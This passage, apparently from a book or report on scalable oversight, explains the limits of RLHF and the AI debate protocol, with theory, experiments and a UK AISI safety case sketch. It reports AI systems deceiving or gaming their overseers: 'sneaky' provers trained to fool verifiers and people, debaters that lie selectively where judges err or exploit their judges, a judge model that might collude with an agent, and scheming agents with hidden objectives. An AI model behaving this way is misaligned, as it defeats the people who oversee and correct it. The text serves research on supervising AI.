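Kirchner and colleagues also deliberately made solutions easier or harder to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier rated highly, which had to be correct when the model was acting as a "helpful" prover and incorrect when it was acting as a "sneaky" one. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, although the provers had trained only against the small model. Training a model to fool the verifier therefore also made it better at fooling people. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer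 problems than a model trained for correctness alone.

### Where direct judgement works

For many tasks, checking the work is easier than doing it, and direct judgement works well. In the 2017 experiments, policies trained on human comparisons reached strong and sometimes superhuman performance in several Atari games, so a person could recognise good play without being able to match it. OpenAI found that human feedback sometimes worked better than the game's own score, because the person shaped the reward better than the game's designers had. RLHF and its variants have also helped produce ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude, which many people find useful.

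The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its reward model was trained on website users' general preferences, without an answer key for the passages. Once the models could read the text, training on those preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Ordinary preferences therefore contained enough information about correctness to produce this gain.

Developers can also train and select raters, as Wen and colleagues did when they tried out 45 people for the passage task and kept 35. They can supply tools, such as the lines that helped the robot hand's evaluators judge depth, software for running tests, or critiques written by another model. More time may help most. The correct answers in the passage benchmark come from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so patient readers can answer the questions that evaluators got wrong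 in three minutes.

People can still judge the output of recent models on demanding professional work, given enough expert time. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on 413 complex questions of the kind that European executives face. Human experts spent more than 4,000 hours on the evaluation, almost ten hours per question across all the models, and used detailed rubrics and checklists. By a fairly generous standard, the best models solved about half of the questions, while human experts solved over 90%. The paper concludes that no automatic measurement yet matches human evaluation on such tasks.

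Few developers could take such care with training data. Wen and colleagues' general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons. If each took an hour, instead of the few seconds that raters spent in 2017, one person would need nearly twenty years of full-time work to complete them.

Time and expertise also help only where experts agree on what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to mental-health questions from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric. The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when their ratings have little in common. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable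 agreement.

Agreement was worst on answers about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could matter most. Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Three raters cannot represent a profession, but a larger panel would not remove this kind of difference. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse.

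Some raters may have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot when asked about values. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

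Direct judgement is most reliable when a rater can see all of the work and check it in the time available, against a standard that others share. Examples include a short factual answer with a source at hand, a summary of a page the rater has read, a robot's movement filmed from enough angles, and a small program with thorough tests. A coding agent's work over several days usually doesn't meet these conditions, because a rater who sees only the final report misses most of what the agent did, and one who receives the full record may need days to read it.

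## How the debate game makes judging easier

A judge who has no time to read several days of an agent's work may still be able to settle the one point two debaters disagree on. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI supported this idea in 2018 with a complexity theory argument about how much a limited judge could decide with the debaters' help.

### The rules and the central claim

In the zero-sum debate game, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a judge picks the winner. Each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. In training, nobody tells either debater to defend a falsehood, so a debater has a reason to lie only if lying wins.

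In a zero-sum game, a debater gains by exposing its opponent's lie. If the trainers instead tried to reward both debaters whenever both were honest, the two could collect that reward by telling the same consistent lie, because the trainers have no independent measure of honesty.

Whether this makes debaters honest depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Leike and colleagues restated the claim as an assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying, and questioned whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

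The researchers tried the idea in an informal game among themselves. Two players see a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge, and it can't be faked. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle that she says has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob has to argue for a dog and can't admit that there is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent something else that fits both the photograph and his earlier story, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

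The possibility that a pixel will be revealed also keeps players honest about the pixels that stay hidden. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to agreeing with her. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win, but published no counts. It also reported that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. The liars were people, who find it hard to invent a detailed story quickly, and a language model may not have that difficulty.

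### One line of argument for a whole tree

All the possible debates about a question form a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something else. If a debate has six statements and there are ten options for each, the tree contains a million complete debates. A right answer has to withstand every objection, so the full reason it is right covers all of the tree's branches, but the judge reads only one path through the tree.

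One path can be enough for the judge because the debaters choose it. Bob attacks Alice's case where he thinks it is weakest. If he is a strong debater and the attack fails, his other attacks would probably have failed too, but the judge learns much less from a weak debater's failure. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur watching two professionals play can't assess their moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

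*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) holds debate to the standard of a comprehensive process in which debaters expand every argument and counterargument and a judge considers every branch of the resulting tree. This process would take too much work to carry out. Debate is meant to produce the same answers with a fraction of the work, so even a perfect debate would give answers no better than those of a judge who had considered the whole tree.

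The rules keep the debate short by letting a debater win on one point. In competitive debating between people, a side loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. In this game, Bob needs to show only one flaw in Alice's case, so she can't protect a false claim by surrounding it with good ones. Judges may find this unnatural. If Alice makes a moving argument and a misleading one, a judge may still want to side with her because of the moving one, even after Bob refutes the other.

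A long chain of reasoning can also become a short debate. If an argument has a thousand steps, Alice states what the first five hundred establish, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They then divide that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single step.

Similarly, a judge doesn't have to read a 100-page report or inspect a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky, because the debaters can show the passages or regions that matter. This works only if what they show is genuine.

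Narrowing the debate is harder when a conclusion depends on many considerations together. One debater can summarise them all and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues expected this to work when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

### A false count of primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a debate about how many primes there are up to some limit. If the limit is 16, there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven.

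Alice has to split her claim in two, so she says that there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then has to split that claim, and they continue until only one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
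| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has checked four small additions and now checks this claim. It is false because 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

Alice can't escape by splitting differently, because two correct halves would add up to the correct total. If her total is wrong, either at least one half is also wrong, or the halves don't add up to her total and she loses at once. If she had told the truth from the start, all her later counts could have been true as well, and whichever half Bob challenged would have led to a true statement. Her best strategy is therefore to begin with six.

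Doubling the range adds only one round. For primes up to about a billion, the debate takes 30 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. But Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he challenges a correct half, Alice can defend it and win with a false total. For a billion numbers, he can count the primes by computer. For a range up to 2^300, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^150 steps, far more than any computer could perform. The judge's work would still be easy, but the game would fail because no debater could find the flaw.

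The same halving method can check a simulation with a huge number of steps, such as one of a physical process. Alice gives the state at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about one step. This works only if each step has one correct result. If chance plays a part, Alice could choose a long series of lucky results, each plausible in itself, that together lead to an outcome that would almost never happen.

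### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Complexity theory gives a way to compare judges who hear different amounts of argument. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time procedure H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. They ask which questions H can settle with different kinds of help.

With no help, H can settle only the questions in P, the analogue of training a model to imitate people's answers.

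H can settle the questions in NP if someone offers it an answer with supporting evidence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. Finding values that make the whole formula true may be very hard, but anyone can check proposed values by substituting them. Training on direct human judgement is analogous to this kind of checking.

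A judge told only that Alaska is the best place for a vacation can't check that no better place exists. But if an opponent can reply with one alternative, a judge who can compare any two places can settle the question. Alice wins only if her opponent can't name a better place, so she has to start with the best one. Questions with this structure, where there must be some x that no reply y can beat, belong to Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy in complexity theory.

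Each further exchange raises the level by allowing a reply to the reply. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

| What the judge hears | Condition for "yes" | Class | Training analogue |
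| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | H(q) | P | Imitating people's answers |
| An offered answer | some x makes H(q, x) true | NP | Reward from direct judgement |
| An answer and one objection | some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P | Two-round game |
| Many rounds of reply | some x, for every y, some z, and so on | PSPACE | Debate |

Almost all complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it, even for P and PSPACE. The idea of provers with unlimited computing power convincing a polynomial-time verifier is older than AI debate. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, it already appeared in Chandra and colleagues' 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, which are abstract computers whose steps alternate between "some" and "every".

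By the theorem in the 2018 paper, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate solves the problem. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row of the table.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without error, including at the final step. It also allows H to be designed for the problem, whereas nobody designs how a human judge reasons. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. It suggests that supervision by a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn, but doesn't establish that people are good enough judges.

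*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later relaxed the premise about computing power for some problems. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is, but the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could verify in full, given enough time.

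#### Why two debaters

Complexity theorists proved in 1992 that a single untrusted system can also convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, provided that the judge can ask random questions. But that proof applies only to computations with an exact mathematical definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that it does not work when some steps require asking a person, for example, whether a passage in a contract is correct, because nobody has a formula for the reply. The result for two debaters still holds in that case.

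Debate assumes that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, which Chen and colleagues think may be unrealistic. They built checks that need only one model, for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The judge can then check a sample of those answers. If the result depends on every answer being right, a sample isn't enough, and other researchers have proved that no single-model method works for all such computations.

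#### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two inputs to that step. If the computation has s simple logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps.

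The paper gives a figure of around 20 checks by the judge for an input of a million bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million and roughly the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, so many questions may need more. Either way, the judge reads only a tiny part of the input. The figure again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it counts only what the judge reads, not how difficult each check would be for a person.

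#### Finding the winning strategy

Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues raise this objection to most earlier theory, which analyses the game as if both debaters already knew how the judge decides. They also doubt that an AI system's main advantage over people will be computing power. No computer that could physically be built is likely to solve the hardest NP problems efficiently, let alone every problem in PSPACE, so a system that seems to solve such problems has probably learned patterns in the cases it encounters.

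In their own model, the debaters start without knowing the judge's procedure and learn about it from one verdict per question. They found cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In these cases, cooperating debaters choose arguments that lead to informative verdicts, which a debater trying to win may have no reason to do. The examples are mathematical constructions, so they don't show how often ordinary training would have this problem.

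### Recognising digits from six pixels

The 2018 paper also contains one experiment, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw a whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The models of the time could not think better than the judge, so hiding most of the image was a substitute for that advantage.

The judge was an image classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, and another trained on four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. One debater then argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel, and could choose misleading pixels but not invent them. The debater whose digit the judge rated higher at the end won.

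| Judge's accuracy | Six pixels | Four pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar need not commit to a digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar commits to a digit in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |

When the liar had to commit to a false digit, the judge did better because the honest debater could choose pixels that ruled out that particular lie. The judge also had only two digits to compare instead of ten, but this alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the lies won. OpenAI's intuition is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

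When debaters did not have to commit to a digit, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one, so it could change its answer as pixels appeared. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, accuracy was 51.0%, barely better than with random pixels. Much of debate's benefit therefore came from making debaters state a claim and keep to it.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The honest debater could not show the black gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

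The experiment differed greatly from a debate between AI systems before a person. The debaters were not trained. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations. The judge was a classifier, without a person's opinions about the answer, and the debate used no words. A later, informal experiment in *my personal research agenda version 1* used debate as a training method on the same kind of images. The reported accuracy was about 95% with a form of debate and about 90% with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed.

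### When telling the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019) generalised the pixel game in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* to find out when optimal debaters would give true answers. In their model, called feature debate, the world consists of many separate facts, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer between 0 and 1 and then reveals up to N facts. The judge updates on those facts by the rules of probability, and a debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

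If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the result can be completely wrong. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and the judge initially gives each part a 50% chance of working. All ten work, but each debater can reveal only five facts. The honest debater shows that five parts work, and the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then gives the machine a 1 in 32 chance of working.

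On other questions, the judge stays uncertain or keeps changing their mind until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the last unseen switch can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects most switches to be off may feel sure after every statement but change sides each time another switch turns out to be on.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem, which the honest debater has to use a statement to answer with the equally unlikely fact that solves it. The passport objection in the vacation debate was one example, and the honest debater answered it with one sentence about expedited service. If every such objection took three sentences to answer, the honest debater would run out of statements first.

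Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence for or against an answer. The strengths of the facts, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), then add up. Both debaters present their strongest evidence, and the order in which they speak doesn't matter. But if they don't have time to present all the evidence, what they leave out can still mislead the judge by its absence. Suppose the truth has twenty pieces of evidence in its favour, each with strength 0.2, and two pieces against it, each with strength 1. A judge who starts from even odds and sees all the evidence gives the truth a probability of 88%. If each debater can present only two pieces, the judge gives it 17%.

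A judge may be able to detect this danger. If debaters present their evidence from strongest to weakest, no remaining piece can be stronger than the last one presented. A judge who knows how many pieces remain can therefore work out how far the verdict might be wrong.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing any debate by reversing the speaking order and seeing whether the result changes. If it changes much, the result probably isn't tracking the truth. In the six-pixel MNIST game, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when it went first and 90.4% when it went second. Without commitment, the gap was much larger, 67.4% against 81.5%. But the test can miss failures. With the ten-part machine, the judge ends up at 1 in 32 whoever speaks first.

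The prime-counting debate depends on Alice making a claim about a whole range of numbers and then having to defend it. The model leaves this out, because its debaters can only reveal individual facts. Allowing such claims makes the hard questions above easy. A debater who says that the ten-part machine is broken has to name a broken part, and the judge checks that part. For the 1,024 switches, Alice can say whether each half has an odd or even number switched on, and ten rounds of halving lead to a single switch. According to Kovařík and Carey, high-level claims that bind the debater who makes them seem critical to the success of debate.

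### A reward model for debates

Irving and colleagues proposed using a reward model to decide most of the debates in training, which would make the setup much like RLHF. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters. It would read a debate and predict which side a person would choose, rather than score an output as it does with direct judgement.

The debaters may need to predict human judgement too. In the 2023 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the computation under dispute can include many questions of human judgement. The debaters answer these using what they learned about people in earlier training or during self-play. A person answers only the few questions that the judge has to settle, so the debaters can work through a very long computation without using more human time. After training, no person takes part, and the system's answer stands unless the opposing debater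 points out a flaw.

Because debate also uses a reward model, it shares the weaknesses of reward modelling. The model reproduces its human judges' systematic errors, and it becomes less reliable when the debaters produce arguments unlike any that people have judged. Irving and colleagues suggest showing the same debates to people and to the reward model and measuring how closely their verdicts agree. This would show where the model differs from the human judges, but not where the judges are wrong.

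## What debate still requires of the judge

A debate narrows a dispute to a question small enough for the judge to settle, but the judge must still answer that question correctly. Suppose the prime-counting debate covers the numbers up to 100, which include 25 primes, and the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, but it looks prime because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Alice claims 26 primes. Each time she splits a range, she gives true counts except for one extra prime in the half that contains 91. Her counts always add up, so Bob can only pursue the false count down to 91 itself. The judge declares 91 prime, and Alice wins. If she had truthfully claimed 25, Bob could have won by disputing her counts down to 91 in the same way.

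This judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers, yet the wrong total always wins, because Alice can put her falsehood where the judge will miss it. Bob could have prevented this by adding that 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge could have checked. Debate can therefore correct a judge's mistake if some further statement would change the judge's mind. If no statement would, the judge is like a rater who can't recognise a bad answer, except that the question is smaller.

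### One check can decide the debate

Theorists have mostly asked how much a judge must inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits of the input and the debaters' messages that a judge can read while an honest debater can still always force the right verdict. They proved that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, this number grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read reduces the number little or not at all.

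The judge in this theorem is a machine that reads bits and applies a rule without error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) represent human judgement as an oracle, a mathematical device that returns a fixed answer to each question. Both papers aim for debates that consult the oracle rarely. If people would answer a question wrongly, the oracle returns their wrong answer, and even a perfectly played debate relies on that answer.

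Because the judge makes so few checks, more depends on each one. If Alice lies about the result of a computation, at least one of the steps she writes down must be false, but she can choose which. She therefore needs only one false step that the judge would accept, even among a trillion.

### Giving up a belief and following the rules

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about what would happen if a debater opened with a false statement that the judge already believed. People tend to judge an argument by what they already believe rather than by whether its conclusion follows, which is called belief bias. One example is the argument that all whales live in the sea and some animals that live in the sea are mammals, so some whales are mammals. The argument is easy to accept because its conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If "mammals" is replaced with "fish",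 the premises are still true and the reasoning is the same, but the conclusion is false.

Belief bias is awkward for debate because the judge hears only one line of argument. If one debater, Bob, relies on a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge thinks is false, his opponent Alice doesn't have to attack it. Strong debaters would also learn to influence the bias, which helps if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurts otherwise. But judges can change their minds, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates moved human judges towards the truth on average.

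In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues thought that if judges were good enough, only the debaters' ability would limit debate in practice. They didn't know whether people were good enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) with the idea that debate usefully amplifies judges only above a minimum level of capability. If so, a poor judge may get no benefit from debate, and only studies of people can show who is good enough. The 2018 paper suggested staging debates between humans, with expert debaters who have more time or information than the judge.

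Judges must also rule against a debater who has one point refuted, even if the debater's other arguments are good. This goes against a sensible habit. People often defend a true conclusion with one bad argument among several good ones, and refuting the bad one doesn't prove the conclusion false, so a judge would normally discard it and weigh the rest. But if judges did that in a debate, Alice could add doubtful claims at no risk. Under the rule, debaters learn not to make claims they can't defend, though the judge can reach the wrong verdict on a particular question if the honest debater makes a mistake.

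*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) predicts that punishing exposed lies will become more useful as debaters get stronger. It also warns that a dishonest debater could convince the judge that the honest one lied. The judge therefore has to recognise a real refutation as well as punish exposed lies.

If the judge can only name a winner, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble on a misleading statement. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. Debaters would then have a reason to avoid gambles that lower their expected score. But the judge would have to say how much better one side was, which is harder than naming a winner.

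### Steps the judge doesn't understand

The 2018 paper imagines a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that this lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters continue until they reach a single inference:

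1. A certain forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor can have only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice rejects the fourth, the judge can rule against her without knowing what a functor is. The fourth follows from the first three by the same reasoning as in this example: the champion is the winner of the final, there is only one final, and a final has only one winner, so there is only one champion. Alice also can't switch to a different objection, because she committed to the location of the *first* mistake.

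Irving and colleagues asked whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other debater fails to point out. They also considered a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still decide very hard questions, but people judging this way may make more mistakes.

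A word can also change meaning between parts of an argument. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raises this problem in its safety case sketch based on debate. Suppose one part of an argument shows that a program is "safe" in the sense that it passed its tests, and another shows that "safe" programs can't damage the network. Each part may look fine to a judge who sees only that part. Some forms of debate include cross-examination, which punishes a debater for this kind of inconsistency, but the form the sketch is based on does not.

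The functor example works because the judge can apply the rules of logic mechanically. People often reason with concepts that nobody has reduced to rules, and a judge who lacks such a concept can't check arguments that use it. Irving and colleagues compare this with probability. A judge who doesn't understand probabilistic reasoning may combine evidence wrongly, and a debater who wants to use it must first convince the judge that it is sound. Arguments from very capable systems might depend on methods that no human knows yet.

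### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a judge of debates between a true answer and a false one picks the false answer 10% of the time on four fifths of questions and 70% of the time on the remaining fifth. The average error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%. A judge who is right 78% of the time may be useful to a person who wants help with a single question.

However, if each debater wins half the time when both defend the same answer, a debater that learns to play well in training will lie on the difficult fifth of questions and tell the truth on the rest. On the difficult questions, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 50% of the time by telling the truth and 70% by lying. Against a lying opponent, it wins 30% of the time by telling the truth and 50% by lying, so lying is better in both cases. By the same reasoning, honesty is better on the other questions.

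| Judge's error after debate | Average error | Best strategy for the debater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% on every question | 22% | Always tell the truth |
| 40% on every question | 40% | Always tell the truth |
| 10% on four fifths, 70% on the rest | 22% | Lie on one fifth |
| 5% on four fifths, 60% on the rest | 16% | Lie on one fifth |

For training, the judge who errs 40% of the time on everything is better than the one who errs 16% of the time on average. Real training is noisier, and an error rate close to one half gives a weak signal, but more training can make up for a weak signal. It can't correct a signal that rewards the wrong answer more often than the right one.

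To benefit from lying selectively, the debater also has to be able to tell the two kinds of question apart. If it can't, it does best by always being honest, because an honest debater beats a liar 78% of the time overall. If it can, selective lying beats constant honesty, but only 54% of the time. A weak debater might never notice this advantage, but a stronger one probably would, so a judge who seemed adequate in early training could become inadequate as the debater improves, even if the judge gets no worse.

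Direct judgement has the same problem. If raters prefer the false answer 70% of the time on the last fifth, and 10% of the model's answers there are false before training, the earlier formula with β = 0.1 predicts that 99.8% will be false after training. Debate helps on questions where the arguments bring the judge's error rate from above one half to below it, but not where the judge still favours the false answer after hearing them. If raters judging alone favoured the false answer on two fifths of questions, and debate reversed that preference on half of them, training would end with false answers on one fifth of questions instead of two fifths. But if debate only reduced the error rate on the last fifth from 70% to 55%, average accuracy would rise from 78% to 81% and lying would still win more often than not on that fifth.

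The judge's errors in the six-pixel MNIST experiment were similarly concentrated under debate. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the lies that still fooled it in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, analysed how systematic judge errors affect debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that these errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also argue that the judge's performance on the worst claims a debater could reach matters more than its average performance. Most experiments measure the average, often with debaters who must defend an assigned answer and have not trained against that judge. Trained debaters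 have since learned to exploit their judges.

### "Good human input" as a premise

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketch one for an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. It might spend 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two.

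The argument for the agent's safety needs four claims to hold: (1) training has brought the agent close to its best strategy in the debate game; (2) an agent with that strategy makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; (3) further training during use stops that fraction from growing; and (4) mistakes at that rate couldn't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about mistakes assumes good human input. Debate is meant to imitate an exhaustive process in which a judge considers the whole tree of arguments, and even that process gives true answers only if the judge is competent. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out in training, so they ask for limits on the systematic errors that human judges make and on those that the model makes in imitating the judges.

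The sketch suggests using trial debates to gather evidence about the human judges. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions nobody can check. On those questions, researchers could only see whether the verdicts looked reasonable or showed a familiar bias, so they would miss unfamiliar biases. Nobody knows how small the judges' systematic error has to be, either. The model that imitates the judges might also misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The sketch proposes tests to show that this model couldn't do this, but the tests may not work for more capable judge models.

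The sketch allows for some remaining errors, assumes that each has the worst possible consequences, and argues that serious harm would require more bad actions than the agent could take before the company resets the datacentre. A low error rate is therefore useful even if the errors aren't random, but only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and says the whole argument isn't that strong with current techniques.

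### Judgements on which experts disagree

The debate about primes ends with a claim that is definitely true or false, but many debates about research would not. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. Someone must eventually estimate how likely the new agent is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective.

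A debate could break this estimate into smaller questions. One might be how relevant an experiment is when it uses a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately gave a fault so they could study that fault. Experts may disagree about how much such a model reveals about a more capable model in which nobody planted one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current forms of debate assume a single person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Splitting a question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how far this is true of safety research.

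Experts can also agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium, the luminiferous aether, although they had no supporting evidence. An eminent physicist judging a debate in 1880 might well have ruled in favour of the aether. Later experiments and Einstein's special relativity corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues warn that mistakes in safety research may not be corrected in time, because a company that wrongly judged an AI system safe might deploy it and cause a catastrophe before anyone found the error.

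Judges also have to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. The rule about refuted points suits this task poorly, because evidence may be weak without being wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

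Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest the new agent isn't scheming. Suppose each paper doubles the odds that it isn't, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI agents work. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and the papers provide no evidence when it is, the chance of scheming is about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or roughly 10%, which is a hundred times higher.

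Each paper might hold up if debated separately. An opponent who noticed the assumption the papers share could point it out, but the judge would still have to decide whether its chance of being false was 2% or 20%, and no smaller factual claim might settle that. The debaters would also miss some shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols, including debate, don't deal satisfactorily with such correlated evidence.

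Questions of value may have no correct answer for a debate to reach. Suppose a hospital can afford either a cancer scanner or another ambulance. Debaters can expose false claims about what each costs and how many patients it would help, but the judge may still have to weigh a few young accident victims against a larger number of elderly cancer patients. Two well-informed judges could disagree about this without either making a mistake. The three psychiatrists who rated answers about mental health disagreed similarly. A debater learns the priorities of whoever judges it, so it would learn to give a different answer if the judge had different priorities.

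People may also hold moral views that they would give up after hearing the right argument. Irving and colleagues weren't sure that debate would change such views, and noted that someone could reasonably trust debate to tell a cat from a dog but not to settle a complex moral question. They proposed testing debate on a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to bias, to see whether the bias shrinks as debates grow from one step to two or three. UK AISI leaves value judgements out of its safety case, while Kenton and colleagues include decisions that trade one value against another in the tasks they intend debate for.

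### Better judges, more judges, or no verdict

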